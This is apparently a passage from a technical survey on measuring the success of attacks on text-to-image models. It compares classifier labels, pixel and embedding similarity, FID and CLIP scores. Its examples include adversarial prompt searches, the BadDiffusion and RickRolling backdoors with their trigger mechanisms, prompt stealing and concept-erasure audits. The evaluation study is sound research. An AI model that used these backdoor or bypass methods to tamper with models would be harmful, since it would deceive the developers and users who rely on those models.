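Under their rule, "wolf" scores 0.30, which is lower than the husky's score. Adding the four probabilities raises "wolf" to 0.65, well above the husky. Summing is more natural because the classes are mutually exclusive and the classifier has placed most of its probability on wolves. The published rates for broad classes might therefore have been higher if the probabilities had been summed.

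How specific the label should be depends on the attacker's aim. If the attacker wants any wolf, checking for "timber wolf" wrongly counts other wolves as failures. If the attacker wants a timber wolf, checking for "wolf" wrongly counts them as successes. Success rates for "dogs" and "Norwich terriers" are not comparable, even with the same model, classifier and number of images.

### Why the harder task has the higher success rate

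In a second task, Maus and colleagues banned words related to the target, which brings the test closer to a real adversarial prompt. They measured the loss of each of the roughly 50,000 tokens on its own and excluded every token that gave the target a log probability above −3 (a probability of about 0.05). Doing this for all 550 classes would have taken too much computation, so they used 12 ordinary classes and 20 broader ones.

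TuRBO met the first criterion for 58.3% of the ordinary classes and 60.0% of the broader ones. Although the restricted task is harder, both figures are higher than in the unrestricted task because Maus and colleagues drew the 32 classes from those that had already met the first criterion there. The 18.5% in the unrestricted task was measured on randomly selected classes.

The fairer starting point for these 12 classes is 100%, and with related words banned, the search succeeded for seven of the 12. But the search involves chance, so some of the classes might have failed if it had run again without the ban.

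If we assume that any class that failed without the ban would also fail with it, the rate for all ordinary classes would be roughly 58.3% of 18.5%, or about 11%. The same calculation gives 25% for the broader classes. But the 58.3% comes from seven successes out of 12, which is compatible with a true rate from about 28 to 85%, so the first estimate could easily be off by a factor of two. One entry for Square Attack must also be wrong, since the listed rates are 0.0% for the first criterion and 10.0% for both together.

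A third task used a subset of the same 32 classes and put the tokens found by the search before a plain request for a picture of a dog, a mountain or the ocean. TuRBO still got the target class ranked first in 25.0% of cases for ordinary classes and 37.3% for broader ones, while Square Attack never did. Because the classes were preselected, these rates also overstate what the search would achieve on randomly chosen classes.

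### The case for labels

Labeling an image with a classifier takes little compute compared with generating it, because the classifier is a small network that runs only once per image. This makes it practical to score every image in a large attack. In the first task, Maus and colleagues allowed up to 5,000 prompts per class with five images each, or as many as 25,000 images for a single class, which would have been impractical for human judges to score.

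Labels are also repeatable. ResNet18 has published weights, so another laboratory can prepare the same image file in the same way and get the same label years later. With CLIP, the evaluator has to publish the version, the full list of labels and the wording of the captions, because changing any of these can change which label scores highest.

A rate based on labels is also easy to understand. If a classifier labelled 80 of 100 images as dogs, readers can interpret the result without a threshold or knowledge of typical similarity scores. They can also check the labels of the other 20 images to see how close the attack came, since a wolf is closer to a dog than a teapot is.

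When the target is a category, the label is a sufficient measure because classifiers are designed to ignore differences within a category. A stricter measure, such as similarity to one photograph of a dog, would reject images that the attacker would accept.

### Where labels fail

A classifier that assigns only one label works poorly on a picture with two objects. Suppose the raw scores are 3.0 for "dog", 3.1 for "cat" and 0 for "car". The probabilities are about 0.46, 0.51 and 0.02, so the label is "cat", although the dog is almost as prominent. A slightly larger dog would change the label to "dog". An evaluator relying on the label would wrongly count this picture as a failure if the attack was meant to add a dog, and as a success if it was meant to replace the dog with a cat. The yes-or-no classifiers in *Tuning Just Enough* avoid this problem because a cat doesn't lower the score for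 "dog", but an evaluator would need two of them to confirm that one animal had replaced the other.

Du and colleagues also found images that merge two subjects into one, such as a feather with the outline of a salmon. Matching by label assigns such an image to only one class. If that class is "feather", the salmon counts as missing even though its outline is visible.

An image with the correct object passes a category-label check even if the scene is wrong. If the target is a cabin in a forest, a classifier with a class for cabins will accept a cabin on a beach. RickRolling would rank first by labels alone among the attacks that Lin and colleagues compared, although it lost most of the requested scene.

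A generated image can also show the wrong member of the right class. Huang and colleagues say that a good attack should produce one specific object rather than a broad category, and they criticise an earlier attack for producing varied members of a class. They argue that an image of a particular politician is more harmful than an image of just any person. Yet their success rate counts any dog as a success, whether or not it is the dog in the training photographs. Their sample images support the claim that their attack produces specific objects, but the success rates they report, 99.3% for their preferred method and 69.4% for the earlier attack, do not measure this.

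Some targets have no ImageNet class. The only people among ImageNet's 1,000 classes are baseball players, grooms and scuba divers. When Maus and colleagues use "person" as a broad class, an ordinary portrait therefore has no correct label and can match only by resembling one of these three. ImageNet also lacks classes for styles, actions and fictional characters. CLIP can handle some of these targets because the evaluator can write a new label, but the result then depends on the wording. In *TILDE*, George, Murata and colleagues (2026) reduce this dependence by averaging an image's similarity to several descriptions of the same thing, such as four ways of referring to the cartoon character Pikachu. They use the average to train a model to avoid the character, but an evaluator could also use it to detect the character.

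Words with two meanings cause a related problem. When Du and colleagues added a ball to a prompt about a bat, the model generated a baseball bat instead of the animal. Images of the animal were closer to the caption "a photo of a bat" in CLIP's embedding space, but images of baseball bats were also close. A classifier with the label "bat" might therefore accept either. ImageNet has two classes named "crane", one for the bird and one for the machine, so an evaluator who uses only the class names gives CLIP two identical labels.

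ImageNet's own labels also contain errors. Each photograph has one label even if it shows several objects, and some classes, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", overlap so much that people can't separate them. A classifier trained on these labels learns the same confusion. Its published accuracy doesn't fully reveal the problem, because the test photographs are labelled the same way, and correct answers are marked wrong where the official label is wrong. Confusion between similar classes makes targeted attacks look weaker and untargeted attacks look stronger. Coarser labels remove much of this confusion, since a label like "eyewear" covers both sunglasses classes. Maus and colleagues report no human check of ResNet18's labels, so how much this affects their results is unknown.

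### Labels in recent work on concept removal

Classifiers remain common in research on concept removal, in which developers edit a model so that it can no longer draw a particular object, style or person. *Zero-Residual Concept Erasure via Progressive Alignment in Text-to-Image Model* (2025) treats lower CLIP accuracy on the removed concept as a sign of stronger removal. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) edits ten models, each to remove one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. CLIP then classifies the images these models generate, including 200 for each of the nine classes that should remain. Successful removal means low accuracy on the removed class and high accuracy on the others.

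The second accuracy is necessary because a broken model also scores well on the first. In *No Concept Escapes the Audit*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) used ResNet50, a larger relative of ResNet18. On images from the generator SDXL, the classifier's accuracy on the concepts to be removed was 87.23% before the edit and 8.15% after it. Two older methods scored better, at 0%, but only because the edited models had collapsed and no longer produced usable pictures. The accuracy before the edit shows that the classifier could recognise most of these concepts in the original model's images. Without it, a low accuracy after the edit could mean that the classifier had never worked on generated images.

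*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) keeps a prompt only if the concept appeared in all five images that the original model made from it, then selects 200 such prompts per concept. Like Maus and colleagues, it tests only on known successes. This suits a claim about the change from a working model to an edited one, but the resulting rate doesn't cover prompts that produced the concept only some of the time.

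Some researchers in this field distrust labels. George and colleagues use a vision-language judge instead of a classifier with a fixed list of labels, because such classifiers cover too few concepts and can be unreliable even on recognisable ones. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) shows images that receive similar classifier predictions even though people see the removed concept much more clearly in some than in others.

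Deng and colleagues raise a different objection, that a classifier can evaluate only the images a model produces from the prompts it receives. They bypassed the prompt by giving edited models a partly noised version of the concept and checking whether the models could reconstruct it. Several editing methods that had withstood adversarial prompts failed this test. For "golf ball", attacks on the edited models rarely succeeded, yet the models could still generate one.

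## Comparing two images by pixels and embeddings

A category label can show that a generated image contains a dog, but not that it is the dog in the attacker's photograph. When the target is an image, the evaluator can compare the two pictures directly. Pixel measures compare the colour values at each position, while embedding measures compare the pictures' embeddings. Moving the whole scene slightly to the left changes most pixel values but should hardly change a CLIP embedding.

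### Mean squared error and structural similarity

For a fixed-image target, where every visible difference counts, the simplest measure is mean squared error (MSE). For two images $X$ and $Y$ with $N$ pixel values each,

$$\text{MSE}(X,Y) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i - y_i)^2$$

Identical images have a mean squared error (MSE) of 0. If pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, the largest possible error is 1. Some papers instead report the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) in decibels, which is $10\log_{10}(L^2/\text{MSE})$, where $L$ is the largest possible pixel value. A higher PSNR means a closer match.

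MSE takes no account of how the differences are arranged. Structural similarity (SSIM) does, by comparing small windows of the two images. Fan, Bao and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Similarity Score for Measuring Visual Similarity at Semantic Level*, set out its three terms. With $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ for the mean brightness of the two windows, $s_x$ and $s_y$ for their standard deviations, $s_{xy}$ for their covariance and $k_1$, $k_2$ and $k_3$ for constants, they are

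$$\frac{k_1 + 2\,\bar x\,\bar y}{k_1 + \bar x^2 + \bar y^2},\qquad \frac{k_2 + 2\,s_x s_y}{k_2 + s_x^2 + s_y^2},\qquad \frac{k_3 + s_{xy}}{k_3 + s_x s_y}$$

The first term compares brightness, the second compares contrast, and the third compares the pattern of light and dark. The small constants prevent division by zero. SSIM multiplies the three terms, each raised to a chosen power (usually 1), and averages the product over all windows. Identical images score 1.

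Suppose a window has a mean brightness of 0.4 and a variance of 0.01. Adding 0.1 to every pixel gives an MSE of 0.01, and so does adding random noise with a variance of 0.01. If we ignore the constants, SSIM is about 0.98 for the brighter window and 0.67 for the noisy one, because brightening leaves the pattern intact.

Both measures work well when an attack is supposed to reproduce one exact picture. In *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*, Chou, Chen and Ho (2022) tested such a backdoor attack, BadDiffusion, on unconditional diffusion models, which generate images from noise without a prompt. The attacker alters some of the training images so that the model produces the target picture when the starting noise contains a trigger pattern. For each setting, the researchers generated 10,000 small images with the trigger and averaged their scores. The table gives the results for two targets, a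 shoe and a pattern named Corner.

| Training images tampered with | Shoe: MSE | Shoe: SSIM | Corner: MSE | Corner: SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.338 | 0.0002 | 0.106 | 0.0010 |
| 5% | 0.102 | 0.626 | 0.0532 | 0.420 |
| 10% | 0.00625 | 0.975 | 0.0026 | 0.964 |
| 20% | 0.00002 | 1.000 | 0.00015 | 0.996 |

In the last row, the generated image matches its target almost exactly. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an MSE of 0.00002 means a typical difference of about 0.004, roughly one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. The attack also worked on larger pictures. With a model trained on faces and a picture of a cat as the target, the average error fell from 0.385 before the tampering to 0.00002 when the attacker had altered half the training images.

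Errors in the middle of the range are harder to interpret. The shoe had an error of 0.102 when the attacker had altered 5% of the training images, and Corner had an error of 0.106 with no attack. An error near 0.1 can therefore mean substantial success or none, depending on the target. To interpret the errors of up to 0.0950 that Lin and colleagues found for fixed-image attacks, a reader likewise needs to know how far an untampered model's images are from the same target.

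The average also doesn't show how the errors are spread across the images. An error of 0.102 is 30% of the untampered model's 0.338, so perhaps two thirds of the images were near-perfect shoes and the rest were ordinary pictures. The SSIM of 0.626 is consistent with that, but also with all 10,000 images being blurry shoes. The evaluator would have to score each image against a threshold to tell these cases apart.

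Reporting two measures can also reveal mistakes. In a test of a defence against the attack, Chou and colleagues list an MSE of 0.00108 for one setting, next to an SSIM of only 0.283. Neighbouring settings with a similar SSIM have MSEs of 0.109 and 0.124, so 0.00108 is probably a misprint for 0.108.

### Shifted and mirrored copies

MSE and SSIM can both rate a plain grey rectangle as a better match than a copy that few people could tell from the original. If the original has black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, and the copy is shifted one pixel to the side, every black pixel lands on a white one and the MSE is 1, the worst possible. The grey rectangle has an MSE of only 0.25, because every pixel is off by 0.5. SSIM is near −1 for the shifted copy and near 0 for the rectangle.

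Fan and colleagues show a milder version of this with ordinary pictures. They altered copies of the pictures in five ways that leave the content recognisable, then scored each copy against its original. MS-SSIM is a version of SSIM that compares the images at several scales. LPIPS, explained below, is a distance, so a lower score means a closer match. Fan and colleagues report 1 minus this distance, but the table gives the distance itself.

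| Change to the copy | PSNR | MS-SSIM | LPIPS distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted | 11.40 | 0.431 | 0.099 |
| Rotated | 13.12 | 0.524 | 0.080 |
| Mirrored | 8.55 | 0.198 | 0.480 |
| Cropped and enlarged | 17.02 | 0.695 | 0.090 |
| Tinted | 18.21 | 0.993 | 0.077 |

The table has only one set of scores per change, so it illustrates the problem without showing how large it usually is. The mirrored copy scores worst on every measure, although it shows the same things. The tinted copy has a nearly perfect MS-SSIM, which would be a serious fault in the measure if the attack were meant to change a colour. Evaluators often compute SSIM from brightness alone, and a tint may leave brightness patterns almost unchanged.

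Pixel measures can also understate how different two images look. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* that blurring changes an image's appearance a great deal but its pixel values little. They attribute this to the assumption in such measures that pixels are independent of one another.

For text-to-image models, the seed is the bigger obstacle to comparing pixels. Images generated from the same prompt with different seeds usually differ in layout, so their pixels don't line up, and even the prompt that produced the target would score poorly. Pixel measures are still useful when the attacker wants one exact image. They can also help when the evaluator compares an original and an altered prompt using the same seed, because much of the layout may carry over.

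### LPIPS

Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) replaces pixel values with the internal values of an image classifier. *AEROBLADE* (2024), a paper on detecting generated images, describes the calculation. The evaluator runs both images through a network such as VGG16, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and takes the outputs of five of its layers. Each layer's output is a grid with many numbers, called channels, at every position. The program subtracts one image's grid from the other's, weights the channels, measures the size of the difference at each position and averages over positions. It then adds up the results for all the layers:

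$$d(x,x_0) = \sum_{l}\frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\big\lVert w_l\odot(\hat y^{\,l}_{hw}-\hat y^{\,l}_{0hw})\big\rVert_2^2$$

Here $\hat y^{\,l}_{hw}$ and $\hat y^{\,l}_{0hw}$ are the normalised outputs of layer $l$ at position $(h,w)$ for the two images, $H_l$ and $W_l$ are the height and width of the layer's grid, and $w_l$ is the vector of channel weights.

The weights come from human judgements. Zhang, Isola and colleagues showed people a small patch of a photograph and two distorted versions of it, and asked which version was closer to the original. They collected about 484,000 answers, each taking roughly three seconds. The distortions included noise, blur, compression, colour changes, small shifts and errors typical of neural networks.

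People can choose which aspect to attend to in this task. For example, Zhang, Isola and colleagues ask whether a red circle is more like a red square or a blue circle, and neither answer is wrong. They therefore ran a second test whose question has a correct answer. They showed people the original for one second, left a gap of a quarter of a second, showed a distorted patch for one second, and asked whether the two were the same.

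Comparisons based on the networks' internal values agreed with people's judgments much better than SSIM did, whether the networks were trained to classify images or trained without labels. Networks with random, untrained weights did much worse, so the advantage comes from training and not just from their design.

The judgements cover a narrower problem than most attack evaluations. Zhang, Isola and colleagues used patches of 64 by 64 pixels, partly to keep the picture's meaning from influencing the answers. Both candidates were altered versions of the same patch, so people never had to decide whether two separate pictures of a cabin were alike. LPIPS also compares each position with the same position in the other image. It tolerates small shifts, because each value in a deep layer summarises a wider area, but it gave the mirrored copy a distance of 0.480.

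### CLIP and DINO

CLIP image similarity compares two images as wholes by taking the cosine similarity of their CLIP embeddings. (Fan and colleagues call this ClipScore, although that name usually refers to a comparison between an image and a text.) CLIP is trained on captioned images, so its training mainly rewards embeddings that capture what captions mention. Training on the caption "a cabin in a forest", for example, does little to make the embedding record which side the door is on. Image similarity is therefore a good measure when the attacker wants the same kind of scene, but a poor one when the goal is to reproduce a particular cabin.

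Fan and colleagues tested the measures on variations of an original image generated by the model unCLIP, increasing the noise so that the variations drifted further from the original. PSNR and SSIM were very low throughout. CLIP similarity fell as the content drifted, while LPIPS changed little. This test resembles an attack evaluation more closely than the distorted patches do, but it favours CLIP because unCLIP generates images from CLIP embeddings. In a separate compression test, CLIP similarity sometimes rose as the images lost detail.

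DINO and its successor DINOv2 are image encoders trained on images without labels or captions. They learn to give similar outputs for differently cropped and recoloured versions of the same photograph. Their embeddings should therefore tolerate changes in framing and colour, but training without captions does not push them to discard details that people rarely describe. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) cites earlier findings that such encoders capture more visual detail than language-trained ones. The usual comparison is again cosine similarity.

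### DreamSim

Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) set out in *DreamSim* to measure similarity in pose, perspective, foreground colour and the number of items. Differences in these features are too large to show in a small patch, and captions often leave them out. The team used text-to-image models to create pictures that were alike in some ways and different in others, and looked for judgements that were nearly automatic and shared by all observers. The resulting dataset, NIGHTS, contains 20,019 triplets of a reference and two candidates, along with people's choice of the closer candidate.

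DreamSim's developers joined the embeddings from three existing encoders, CLIP, OpenCLIP (an openly released version of CLIP) and DINO, into one long list. They then adjusted the encoders on the triplets so that the candidate people chose would end up closer to the reference. *Not Every Image is Worth a Thousand Words* (2024) describes this process and uses DreamSim to study originality in generated images. An MIT thesis from the same project as DreamSim, *Learning New Dimensions of Human Visual Similarity using Synthetic Data*, finds that the measure gives most weight to foreground objects and meaning but also responds to colour and layout. According to the thesis, DreamSim also works on real photographs, where it outperformed earlier learned measures and large vision models at finding similar images.

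DreamSim is closer to the attack setting than LPIPS because people made their choices on generated images. But the triplets test only whether a measure puts two candidates in the right order. *DiffSim* (2024), which compares images using the internal values of a diffusion model, describes this test, which uses 2,120 held-out triplets. Researchers score each candidate against the reference and check whether people chose the one with the higher score. Guessing would be right half the time. Even a measure that was right every time could give a true match 0.6 in one triplet and a clear miss 0.7 in another, so a perfect result would not provide a threshold for counting an image as a match.

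A same-or-different test would be more relevant to that threshold. The NIGHTS project ran one, but the data from it were not yet public when *LipSim* (2023) proposed a similarity measure that is hard to fool. *LipSim* could therefore use only the triplets.

More recent work keeps the relative comparisons but specifies which aspect to compare. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) argues that people struggle to give consistent similarity scores and are more reliable when they compare pictures. It asks them to pick the odd one out of three pictures with respect to, for example, lighting, pose or background. The other two form the closest pair for that aspect. A single DreamSim distance can't reflect answers that change with the aspect.

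Copy-detection embeddings, such as SSCD, have the narrower purpose of finding edited copies of a known picture. They are trained to place an image close to its cropped, filtered or overwritten versions and far from other images, even those of the same subject. A tinted crop of the target should score high, and a new photograph of the same cabin should score low. These embeddings suit an attack meant to make a model reproduce a particular picture, such as one from its training data, but they would miss nearly every success if the attacker would accept any view of the cabin.

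### Calibration between a floor and a ceiling

A similarity of 0.78 means little on its own, because unrelated images rarely score anywhere near 0 and good matches rarely reach 1. The evaluator can measure both ends of the useful range. The floor is the average similarity between the target and unrelated images from the same model. The ceiling is the average similarity between the target and other images from the target's own prompt, generated with different seeds. The attack's position in this range is

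$$\text{share of the range} = \frac{\text{attack} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

In an invented example, unrelated images score 0.55, two images from the target's own prompt score 0.88, and the attack scores 0.78. The attack covers (0.78 − 0.55) / (0.88 − 0.55) = 0.23 / 0.33, or about 0.70 of the range between the first two scores. Because this figure is based on average similarity, it does not mean that the attack succeeded 70% of the time.

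The result depends on the floor. If an attack tries to turn a backpack in a forest into a cabin in a forest, pictures of the backpack already share the forest with the target. If those pictures score 0.70 and we use that as the floor, the same attack covers only 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44, of the range. The lower floor shows how close the images are to the target overall, and the higher one shows how much of that closeness the attack produced.

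A target photograph has no prompt of its own, so the evaluator can estimate the ceiling by writing a careful description of the photograph and generating images from it. A poor description lowers the ceiling and makes the attack look better. If the attack reproduces details that the description left out, its score can exceed 1.

Calibration also makes different measures easier to compare. If a second measure has a floor of 0.10 and a ceiling of 0.60, an attack that scores 0.45 covers 0.70 of the range, the same share as the earlier score of 0.78. People may still not find the images equally similar, because equal steps in cosine similarity may not look equally large.

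### Two studies with real target images

In prompt stealing, the attacker has a generated image and tries to recover a prompt that reproduces it, so every test has an actual target image. In *PROMPTMINER*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took 50 prompts from each of three collections and generated target images with four models. They then ran each recovered prompt on the model that had made its target. The table shows some results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on MS COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. BLIP is an ordinary captioning model, and VGD and PH2P are earlier methods of recovering prompts. The last column shows the cosine similarity between text embeddings of the recovered and original prompts.

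| Method | CLIP image similarity | LPIPS distance | Similarity of the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptMiner | 0.933 | 0.342 | 0.664 |
| BLIP | 0.858 | 0.458 | 0.660 |
| VGD | 0.816 | 0.700 | 0.424 |
| PH2P | 0.673 | 0.724 | 0.041 |

PH2P's prompts have almost nothing in common with the originals, yet its images reach a similarity of 0.673. The raw scale can therefore be misleading, although 0.673 is not a true floor, because a strange prompt may still produce a related picture. In the first two rows, BLIP recovers the wording about as well as PromptMiner does, but its images are further from the targets, so measuring prompt similarity can't replace measuring image similarity.

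VGD compares much better with other methods on CLIP similarity than on LPIPS. On a scale from PH2P at the bottom to PromptMiner at the top, VGD is 55% of the way up by CLIP similarity but only 6% by LPIPS. VGD's images may show roughly the right subject with a different layout or texture, which would explain the gap.

Li and colleagues also tested 50 images from unknown generators. PromptMiner had a CLIP similarity of 0.863, compared with 0.803 for the next best method, but its LPIPS distance of 0.622 was barely lower than the next lowest, 0.627. LPIPS may be unable to separate the methods here because a different generator rarely reproduces the target's layout, so even the best images are far from the target. The CLIP result is weaker evidence because PromptMiner searches for prompts that raise CLIP similarity to the target, and not all the other methods do. A user study on images from the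 three main collections also favoured PromptMiner, so its advantage on those images isn't only an effect of the measure.

The second study, *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2025), had ordinary participants instead of attackers. The researchers asked 1,893 people to make at least ten attempts at reproducing a target photograph or graphic as closely as they could. Each person received one of 15 targets and used DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3 or a version of DALL-E 3 that rewrote their prompts. Because the same prompt can produce different images, the researchers generated ten from every prompt and averaged their CLIP similarities to the target.

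People with DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher on average than people with DALL-E 2 (95% confidence interval 0.0104 to 0.0224), a difference of 0.19 standard deviations. To help readers interpret this difference, Jahani and colleagues show example pictures that scored about 0.0164 above and below the average. They don't calibrate the scale between a floor and a ceiling. If its range were 0.33, as in the illustration above, the improvement would be about 5% of that range.

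By averaging over ten images, the researchers could also separate the model's effect from the prompt's. They ran the DALL-E 2 participants' prompts on both models. Switching to DALL-E 3 alone raised the similarity by 0.0084, and the prompts written for DALL-E 3 added another 0.0079. Differences this small would be hard to detect with one image per prompt, because random variation between seeds would add much more noise to each score.

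An average score doesn't show how often an attack works. If one prompt produces ten images that each score 0.75, and another produces five at 0.90 and five at 0.60, both average 0.75, but the second may have produced the target in half its images and the first in none. An evaluator who keeps the separate scores can report both the average and the share of matches.

Jahani and colleagues repeated every analysis with DreamSim and reached the same conclusions, and the two measures correlated strongly. This makes it less likely that the result depends on a peculiarity of CLIP's scale. But DreamSim contains CLIP and OpenCLIP encoders, so much of its embedding may also lack details that CLIP-type encoders miss. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated measures would be.

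### Different images with nearly identical embeddings

*Eyes Wide Shut?* searches systematically for such details. The researchers took pictures from ImageNet and LAION-Aesthetics, a large set of web images, and embedded them with both CLIP and DINOv2. They kept pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2. They reason that if two visibly different pictures have almost the same CLIP embedding, CLIP must have encoded at least one of them ambiguously.

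In the illustration above, two images from the same prompt had a CLIP similarity of 0.88. A visibly different pair that scored 0.95 would pass any threshold below 0.88. If the attacker's target depends on that visible difference, CLIP similarity will count failures as matches, and raising the threshold to exclude them would reject true matches first.

Because the search selects for such pairs, it shows that they exist but not how common they are. It also relies on DINOv2 to identify pictures that look different, so it cannot find a difference that both encoders miss. When evaluating an attack, it helps to compute a second similarity with an encoder trained without captions and to look at the images on which the two similarities disagree.

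Fan and colleagues note that CLIP also tends to confuse which object acts on which, so it may treat "the horse eats the grass" and "the grass eats the horse" as nearly the same. Their measure, SeSS, divides each picture into objects, predicts how the objects relate and looks for the best pairing of objects across the two pictures. This pairing makes up 90% of the final score, and CLIP similarity between the whole images makes up the other 10%. They tuned these weights and the measure's other settings on human similarity scores for about 100,000 sets of images.

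SeSS scored all five altered copies in the earlier table, including the mirrored one, between 0.836 and 0.915. But its scores rarely fall below 0.3, so, like CLIP similarity, it needs a measured floor. It is also less accurate on pictures without distinct objects. And because it uses CLIP to compare individual objects, it can still miss details within them that CLIP doesn't record.

### FID compares sets of images

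Papers on image generators often report the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which uses embeddings but doesn't measure whether an image matches a target. The evaluator embeds a large set of real images and a large set of generated ones with Inception, an image classifier, and computes the mean $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of each set. With $r$ for real and $g$ for generated,

$$\text{FID} = \lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

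A low FID means the two sets of images have similar averages and similar variety. A single image has no variety to compare, so its FID would mostly reflect how far it is from an average picture.

Even on a large set of images, FID doesn't measure whether each image matches its target, because it compares the two sets as wholes. Suppose an embedding is a single number, and an attack has two targets with embeddings 0 and 10. If the attack produces an image with embedding 10 for the first target and one with embedding 0 for the second, each image is 10 away from its target. The FID is still 0, a perfect score, because the two sets contain the same numbers.

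Chou and colleagues use FID appropriately, to check whether the tampered model still generates good pictures without the trigger. They compare 10,000 such pictures with the 50,000 training images. When the target was a hat, the FID was 8.53 with 5% of the training images altered and 8.89 with 20%, so quality hardly changed. Over the same range, the MSE between the hat and the images generated with the trigger fell from 0.158 to 0.00001.

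## Comparing the image with a text description

Many targets exist only as descriptions, such as "a cabin in a forest", and an evaluator can write a thousand descriptions much faster than they can collect a thousand photographs. Some evaluators use a description even when they have a target photograph, because it specifies which features matter, whereas image similarity can also respond to features the attacker doesn't care about, such as the camera angle.

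Replacing the target image with a sentence also loses information. "A cabin in a forest" is true of many pictures, so a score based on it can't show whether an image contains one particular cabin. Details the writer leaves out, such as the lighting or the position of the door, aren't tested. A longer description recovers some of them, but an exact layout or a person's face is hard to put into words.

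### The CLIP score and its scales

The usual measure is the CLIP score, which for a single image $x$ and text $t$ is

$$s(x,t) = \cos\big(E_{\text{img}}(x),\,E_{\text{txt}}(t)\big)$$

Evaluating an attack that tries to replace one object with another requires comparing the image with both the target text and the original prompt. This table gives invented scores for an attack that tries to turn a backpack in a forest into a cabin in a forest.

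| Picture | Score with the target text | Score with the original text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cabin in a forest | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| A backpack in a forest | 0.22 | 0.31 | −0.09 |
| People in a forest | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| A cabin and a backpack in a forest | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.01 |

If the evaluator counts every positive difference as a success, the last two pictures pass, although neither shows a completed swap. Requiring a difference of at least 0.05 excludes both pictures. A threshold of 0.27 on the target score alone would exclude the picture of people but accept the one with both objects.

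Papers report the CLIP score on at least three scales. *CLIPScore* (2021), which introduced it as a way to judge image captions, sets negative values to 0 and multiplies the rest by 2.5:

$$\text{CLIPScore}(x,t) = 2.5 \times \max\big(s(x,t),\,0\big)$$

The highest possible value is therefore 2.5, as *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) points out, but real values stay far below it. Raw similarities in the original study ran from roughly 0 to 0.4, and the factor of 2.5 stretches that range to roughly 0 to 1. *Faster Diffusion* (2023) notes that papers that rescale get values around 0.75, while those that don't get around 0.3. *Fine-tuning Flow Matching Generative Models with Intermediate Feedback* (2025) multiplies the cosine by 100 instead. A raw similarity of 0.3 can thus appear as 0.3, 0.75 or 30, depending on the paper.

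Multiplying by a constant doesn't change which image scores higher. But *CLIPScore* warns that its constant suits only ViT-B/32, a small version of CLIP that divides the image into patches of 32 by 32 pixels. Larger versions can produce a different range of similarities, so if two papers used different versions, converting their scores to the same scale doesn't make them comparable.

### What a score of 0.30 means

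In *Rickrolling the Artist*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022) altered Stable Diffusion's text encoder so that a hidden trigger character makes the model draw a fixed target, such as "a white teapot". This is the RickRolling attack in the earlier comparison of backdoors. They argued that an attack success rate cannot easily describe this behaviour, and reported the average CLIP score between the images and the target text. To measure what an ordinary, successful image scores, they gave an unaltered model 35 target texts as plain requests and generated 100 images from each. The average score was 0.303, with a spread of about 0.03.

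A score near 0.30 is therefore about what this model achieves when someone asks for the target directly. The researchers computed the scores with an unaltered ViT-B/32. They had tampered with the encoder of a larger version, ViT-L/14, so the measure did not rely on the component under attack.

They also varied the weight training gave to the link between trigger and target. With a weight of 0, the model never learned the link and drew pictures unrelated to the target. Those pictures give a measured floor and the plain requests give a ceiling, so the calibration from the previous section applies.

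| Weight of the link | Average CLIP score | Share of the range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.157 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.190 | 0.23 |
| 0.005 | 0.280 | 0.84 |
| 0.01 | 0.296 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 0.308 | 1.03 |

Unrelated pictures score 0.157 and direct requests score 0.303, a difference of only about 0.15. A reader who expected scores to run from 0 to 1 would think both were poor and not very different. The attack in the last row scores 0.005 higher than the direct-request ceiling, but the attack scores cover five targets and the ceiling covers 35. Struppek and colleagues found that the choice of targets shifts the scores systematically, so this gap is not evidence that the attack beats a direct request.

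A text that is partly wrong can score almost as high as a correct one. *FINEMATCH* (Hua, Shi and colleagues, 2024) contains 49,906 pairs of images and captions in which human annotators marked every mismatch. Each caption has zero to three errors in the things shown, their attributes, their relations or their number.

For some of these pairs, GPT-4 had added the errors to a caption that fitted the image, so Hua and colleagues compared the CLIP scores of the original and altered captions. The originals mostly scored higher, but only slightly. The gap might have been larger if the team had not used CLIP scores to discard altered captions that matched their images very poorly. Even so, a score close to that of a plain request doesn't guarantee that the image fits every detail of the text.

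The length and detail of the text also affect the score. *AlignGPT* (2024) shows that texts describing more of an image tend to score higher than texts describing only part of it. Struppek and colleagues likewise found higher scores for long, detailed target prompts than for short ones. An evaluator who expands "a cabin" into a full description of the scene may therefore raise the score of the same image. If one attack has short targets and another has long ones, their average scores don't show which attack works better.

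CLIP is poorly suited to some kinds of image. *Learning to Generate Semantic Layouts for Higher Text-Image Correspondence in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2023) examined a model trained to generate scenes like those in Cityscapes, a set of street photographs for driving research. The CLIP score rose and fell without a clear pattern as the researchers strengthened the prompt's influence, which should have brought the images closer to the text. They suspect that Cityscapes differs too much from CLIP's training data, which is not public, and they stopped using the score for these images.

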